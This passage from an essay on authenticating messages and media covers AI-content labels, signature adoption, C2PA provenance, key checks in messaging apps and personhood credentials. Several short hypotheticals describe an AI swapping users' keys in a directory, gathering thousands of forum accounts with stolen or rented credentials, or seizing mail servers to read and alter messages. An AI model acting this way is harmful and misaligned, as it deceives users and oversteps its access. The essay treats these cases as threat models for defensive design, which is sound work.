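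The filter also has to be on the reader's side and at least roughly as capable as the attacker. Christiano thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with in practice, though not especially hard in principle. The false BBC headlines show that software between a reader and a message can do harm even without an attacker.

### Labels, and a way back to the original

Provenance can still add a signed statement that an AI wrote or altered a text, along with a link to the original.

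Labeling a message as AI-generated does little by itself to make it less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. A label can even make people more receptive. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Stanford Graduate School of Business) describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing arguments when they thought an AI had written them.

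Whether people consider AI persuasion legitimate also matters, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion leaves this out. Someone who knows that a campaign's volunteer is an AI can decline to talk to it, which is a better defence than arguing if the AI can produce 37 claims in 14 minutes.

A label for writing assistance would be more useful if it showed how much the AI had contributed. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the AI changed readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points when it knew only how strongly the writer agreed with a statement, but by 4.8 when it rewrote the writer's full paragraph. An "AI-assisted" label would not distinguish these cases, but Lena's mail program could include in the signature a record that she supplied a few notes and the assistant wrote the rest. The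 record would be reliable only if the program were honest, and anyone could avoid it by pasting an AI's text into an ordinary message.

The link to the original would have helped most with the false headlines. If the phone had shown the BBC's own words beside the summary, with a check that they were unaltered, readers could have seen the mistake in seconds. The link would help less with a long report, because people have it summarised to avoid reading it. For Lena's email, the equivalent would be attaching the original notes, which Lena might prefer to keep private.

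Neither addition would have exposed the chatbot that argued about UBI, because users already knew it was an AI and there was no original to link to. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send chatbots the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in the answers. If companies signed their chatbots' replies, users could also prove to auditors what a chatbot had told them, which they can't do with screenshots because anyone can fake one. Auditors might then detect a slant across thousands of conversations that was too faint to notice in one, if enough users shared theirs.

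## Who pays for authentication, who checks it, and what it costs in privacy

Signed chatbot replies would help auditors only if companies signed them and users shared them, and neither group would gain much by doing so. The people who pay for authentication are often not the people it protects, which also slows adoption of most of the systems in the earlier sections.

A telephone carrier that verifies every customer's right to a number does more work than a competitor that only asks customers to tick a box, and may lose customers to that competitor. The people it protects from fraudulent calls are often other carriers' customers, who pay it nothing. In routing, a network that publishes signed records gains little until other networks check them, and a network that checks them spends money partly to protect other networks' addresses. A company with a strict email authentication policy risks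 losing some of its own mail, while much of the benefit goes to people who no longer receive forgeries in its name.

Regulators can change these incentives with fines, and large companies can change them by refusing traffic. But people under this kind of pressure tend to comply in the easiest way. When Google and Yahoo required a DMARC policy, many domain owners published one that does nothing to stop forgeries.

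Website certificates were easier to introduce. A shop that installs one protects its own customers immediately, even if no other shop has one, because the customers' browsers already check certificates.

### When a missing signature becomes suspicious

A forger who can't sign a message can send it unsigned. Whether this works depends on how many honest people also send unsigned messages. Suppose Lena receives 1,000 honest messages and 10 forgeries, and none of the forgers can sign.

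| | 45% of honest messages signed | 99% of honest messages signed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and signed | 450 | 990 |
| Honest and unsigned | 550 | 10 |
| Forged and unsigned | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that an unsigned message is a forgery | 1.8% | 50% |
| Honest messages lost for each forgery blocked | 55 | 1 |

Before checking for a signature, Lena would put the chance of forgery at about 1%. If 45% of honest messages are signed, a missing signature less than doubles that chance. A mail program that rejected unsigned messages would be useless to her, so no provider would enable that rule, and without it senders have little reason to start signing. American telephone calls are still close to this level of signing. If 99% of honest messages are signed, a missing signature is strong evidence of forgery, but a warning may still be better than a block because half of the blocked messages would be honest.

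The web has moved from the first column to roughly the second. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 30–45% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015. The share reached 95–99% by around 2020 and then almost stopped growing. Chrome began only in October 2026 to ask all users for permission before opening a public website without HTTPS, according to *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026).

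Even at that level, a warning for every insecure page would have annoyed people, so Google left out private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Thousands of home networks use the same address, so no certificate authority can decide who owns it. Chrome also doesn't repeat the warning for an insecure site that someone visits regularly. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google also contacted the companies behind most of the remaining insecure page loads. Thompson and colleagues say many of these companies could switch without much difficulty but had never paid attention to the problem.

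The example overstates how well signatures work in one respect, because forgers sometimes get valid ones, as the phishers did from Google and the New Hampshire robocaller did from Lingo. If five of the ten forgeries had a valid signature, the chance that an unsigned message was forged would fall from 50% to 33% in the second column. The five signed forgeries would look safer than they would with no signature system, because only about 0.5% of signed messages would be forged.

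### What people notice and understand

When software can't simply block a message, someone has to interpret the result of the check. *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* (Lemos, 2015) reports that few people read or understood browser warnings, but that a design which made the safe choice more prominent could steer them towards it. Good design can therefore help people choose safely even if they don't understand certificates.

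Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp rely on users to compare safety numbers. In Turner's *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, people compared numbers like these. Harmless mistakes were rare at every length, but mistakes that endanger security became significantly more common as the numbers got longer. A longer number is harder for an attacker to imitate exactly, but people may miss a small difference. Turner concludes that these numbers give considerably less protection than experts usually assume.

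Automatic checks spare users the comparison but can still confuse them. For *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore* (2025), Fischer, Keil and colleagues interviewed 16 people in Germany who used WhatsApp on Android phones. Each participant added a new contact called Emma and ran WhatsApp's key check, as if they were about to send her credit card details. The researchers deliberately didn't explain the check beforehand. Afterwards, some participants felt a little safer, some felt no different, and some felt less safe. One had assumed that WhatsApp encrypted every chat and now thought that encryption started only with the check. Another found the check too fast to be convincing.

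One participant wondered what would happen if a thief put a stolen SIM card into another phone: "In the end I still don't know who is holding the phone." The 2026 Signal takeovers were possible because authentication has this limit. Half of the participants were friends or relatives of the researchers, or were recruited through them, so the interviews show which misunderstandings exist but not how common they are.

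Fischer and colleagues think such checks are useful mainly because they deter a company from swapping keys, even if most users ignore them. Suppose, for illustration, that each swapped key has a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will check and report it. An AI that controlled the key directory and swapped one person's key would escape notice 99.9% of the time. If it swapped 10,000 people's keys, its chance of escaping notice would be about 1 in 22,000. So a few careful users can protect everyone against mass manipulation, but they do little when an attacker targets one person, such as a minister.

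That minister would be safer if every phone checked keys automatically. In *Whom do you trust?*, Pusch, Ford and colleagues (2025) attribute the slow adoption of earlier systems to manual steps. They propose a system in which every user's app automatically checks the whole key directory.

### Labels that change the wrong beliefs

Content credentials, the labels that display a picture's C2PA history, can make people trust a news outlet more. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed article previews to 6,114 people in the US, Britain and Norway. Compared with no label, trust in the outlet rose by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale with a logo under the picture, by 0.29 with the source, date and place added, and by 0.50 with a full history that included details of edits and checks. The logo alone made no difference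 in the US. Outlets that people distrusted gained slightly more than trusted ones.

The researchers put the details directly under the picture, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice them or tap a logo to find them. More worryingly, the researchers filled in details themselves where they couldn't find a picture's real history, and they used the same placeholder text for the edits. Participants had no way to tell. If a detailed history increases trust whether or not it is accurate, a false one with a valid signature, like those Horshack got from a Nikon camera, could increase it too.

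Provenance information can also make people doubt honest media. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an experiment with 595 social media users in the US and Britain. The information helped them doubt deceptive media, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the provenance information itself seemed unreliable, some participants disbelieved honest media.

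A larger study tested simple "AI-Generated" labels, which don't involve signatures. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 Americans and Europeans judge 24 social media posts, each with a picture. When a false claim came with an AI-generated picture, a label raised the chance that people rejected the claim from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims that came with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI-generated pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

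They seem to have taken the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, although it described only the picture. Explaining the labels may not prevent this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research on warning labels in which unlabelled items became more believable to participants even after they had learned how the labelling worked.

Chrome's method demands less of people because it interrupts them only when a check fails. But this works only if failures are rare. On a platform where most genuine pictures have no signature, users would face constant warnings and learn to ignore them.

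### The risk of signing and the risk of not signing

For some people, the main drawback of signing is the risk of being identified. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, cites a photographer who documents human rights abuses and a whistleblower who signs a recording with a credential from their employer. Paquin is a cryptographer at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, so this criticism comes from inside the project. The issuer of a C2PA certificate can always recognise it. Even if the certificate contains no name, anyone can see that two pictures have the same signer, so a holiday photograph that reveals who took it could also identify that person as the source of the human rights footage.

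Such people could choose not to sign, but that becomes riskier as signing spreads. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a C2PA manifest "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". That is a fair description while few people sign, but in the earlier example, half of the unsigned messages were forgeries once 99% of honest messages were signed.

Suppose all ten honest unsigned messages in that example came from one country, where phones can't sign or people don't dare to. A platform that blocked unsigned messages would silence all ten senders. But if nobody in that country signs anything, a missing signature there is no reason for suspicion, and the 50% figure doesn't apply. A filter that relies on the worldwide average would miss this, and so would many readers.

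### Signing without giving a name

Paquin compares four ways to protect a signer:

| Method | Can viewers link two pictures to one signer? | Can an issuer trace the signer? | Does C2PA support it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signer makes their own certificate | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for every picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable signatures | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary certificate | No | No | In part |

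An artist who wants a recognisable pseudonym can use a certificate they made themselves, but such a certificate can't show that a photographer works for Reuters. Google's Pixel 10 phones use a new certificate for every picture. This hides from the public which pictures came from the same phone, but a government could still try to get that information from the issuer.

With unlinkable signatures, an issuer signs a credential that lists facts about the photographer, such as their name and news agency. For each picture, the photographer's software turns the credential into a fresh proof that reveals only the agency. With the last method, the photographer signs in the ordinary way, and software then replaces the signature with a zero-knowledge proof. This proof shows that the picture is unchanged and that its signer had a valid certificate from a trusted issuer, but reveals nothing else. Paquin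 has built prototypes of both methods, but existing verification tools can't check the results.

Strong anonymity would make it harder to limit the damage from a case like Nikon's. Paquin's zero-knowledge proof shows that the certificate was valid when the software anonymised the picture. If the issuer later discovered that one camera had signed false pictures, viewers couldn't tell which anonymous pictures came from that camera, so they would have to distrust every picture from the issuer or none. Paquin doesn't discuss this drawback, but it follows from the design. None of these methods can hide what the picture itself shows, such as which window someone took it from.

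*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that C2PA has already weakened its security to protect privacy, and did not do it well. The standard makes it optional to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, because the check can expose which picture someone is looking at. But it permits only checks on one certificate at a time and forbids software from downloading a list of all revoked certificates, which would reveal much less.

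The standard also lets a camera leave some data outside the signature so that photographers can delete it later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location unsigned in this way. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed picture, and a verification tool displayed the false one without a warning. They suggest protecting such data with additional signatures, which would let photographers remove it without letting others alter it. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard have adopted some of their proposals, but version 2.4 addressed none of the rest.

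### Proving that someone is a person

In the debate about filters, Christiano's defence depended on limiting how many identities one attacker could get. Websites could enforce this limit by demanding passports, but then nobody could speak anonymously. In *Anonymous credentials* (2026), a cryptographer worries that bad legislation and the spread of AI are leading to a "privacy dystopia", and considers anonymous authentication the most important topic in the field.

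*Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a way to limit identities without revealing them:

1. Lena shows an issuer that she is a real person, often with a step that requires her to appear in person. The issuer tries to give each person only one credential.
2. When Lena joins a forum, her software proves that she has a valid credential and creates a pseudonym for that forum. The forum can recognise her when she returns, and can ban her, but doesn't learn her name.
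3. On another website she gets a different pseudonym. Nobody can use the credential to connect the two, even if both websites and the issuer share their records.
4. From time to time Lena has to renew the credential or prove again that it is hers.

An AI that wanted 20,000 accounts on the forum would then need the credentials of 20,000 people. It might steal some and rent others from people who need money. Renewal makes this more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The limit also applies to each issuer separately, so a forum that accepts five issuers may let one person open five accounts.

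The anonymity also covers only what the credential reveals, so Lena's writing style or network address could still identify her. If a government issues the credentials, it may be able to force websites to hand over their records. The credential shows only that a person enrolled, so Lena could still let an AI write everything she posts.

Existing systems test for personhood in different ways, and AI weakens some of them. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) mentions Idena, which uses a Turing test to tell people from machines. That is a poor barrier now that people willingly chat with AI for hours. BrightID and Proof of Humanity rely on people who vouch for one another, so an AI with a few stolen accounts could use them to vouch for people it made up. Iris scans are harder to fake, but many people will object to giving an organisation a record of their eyes, and no one can replace an iris if that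 record leaks.

### A few organisations to deceive or compel

Most forms of authentication already depend on a few organisations. Email has changed the most. Berezin found that 44.6% of popular domains with email ran their own mail server in 2016, but only 22.4% did in July 2026. Google now receives the mail of 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft that of 16.8%, while the next largest company has 1.9%. An AI that gained control of either company's mail servers could read millions of people's messages and alter them after the signature check. A government could try to do the same with a court order.

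Browser makers have similar power over certificates. When Chrome stops trusting authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027, it will show a full-page warning on any site that still depends on one, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Websites have a little over three months to comply or lose visitors. Anyone who wanted browsers to keep trusting a dishonest authority, or to drop an honest one, would need to pressure only a few companies.

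Concentrating power in a few companies also has advantages. Chrome could introduce its HTTPS warnings because so many people use it, and a large mail provider can afford better security staff than a small business. Without such companies, most of these systems would probably have stayed in the first column of the example.

Defenders of these systems also point out that public logs make misconduct visible. If a court forces a certificate authority to certify a false key, or an attacker tricks it into doing so, the certificate can appear in a log that anyone can search. Messaging services' key logs work on the same principle. The argument is strong for repeated secret abuse by a company with a reputation to lose, but weaker for an attacker who needs only one afternoon. The Softaculous attacker succeeded even though the fraudulent certificate soon appeared in a public log.

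Even with a log, users still have to trust someone. Fischer and colleagues point out that WhatsApp users' phones rely on a single outside service, which WhatsApp chose, to guarantee that everyone sees the same key directory.

Logs of keys and certificates also don't cover messages. If a mail provider changed Lena's message before signing it, or quietly deleted it, no log entry would show this. She could run her own mail server instead, but Berezin notes that it has become hard to get other providers to accept mail from a new server.
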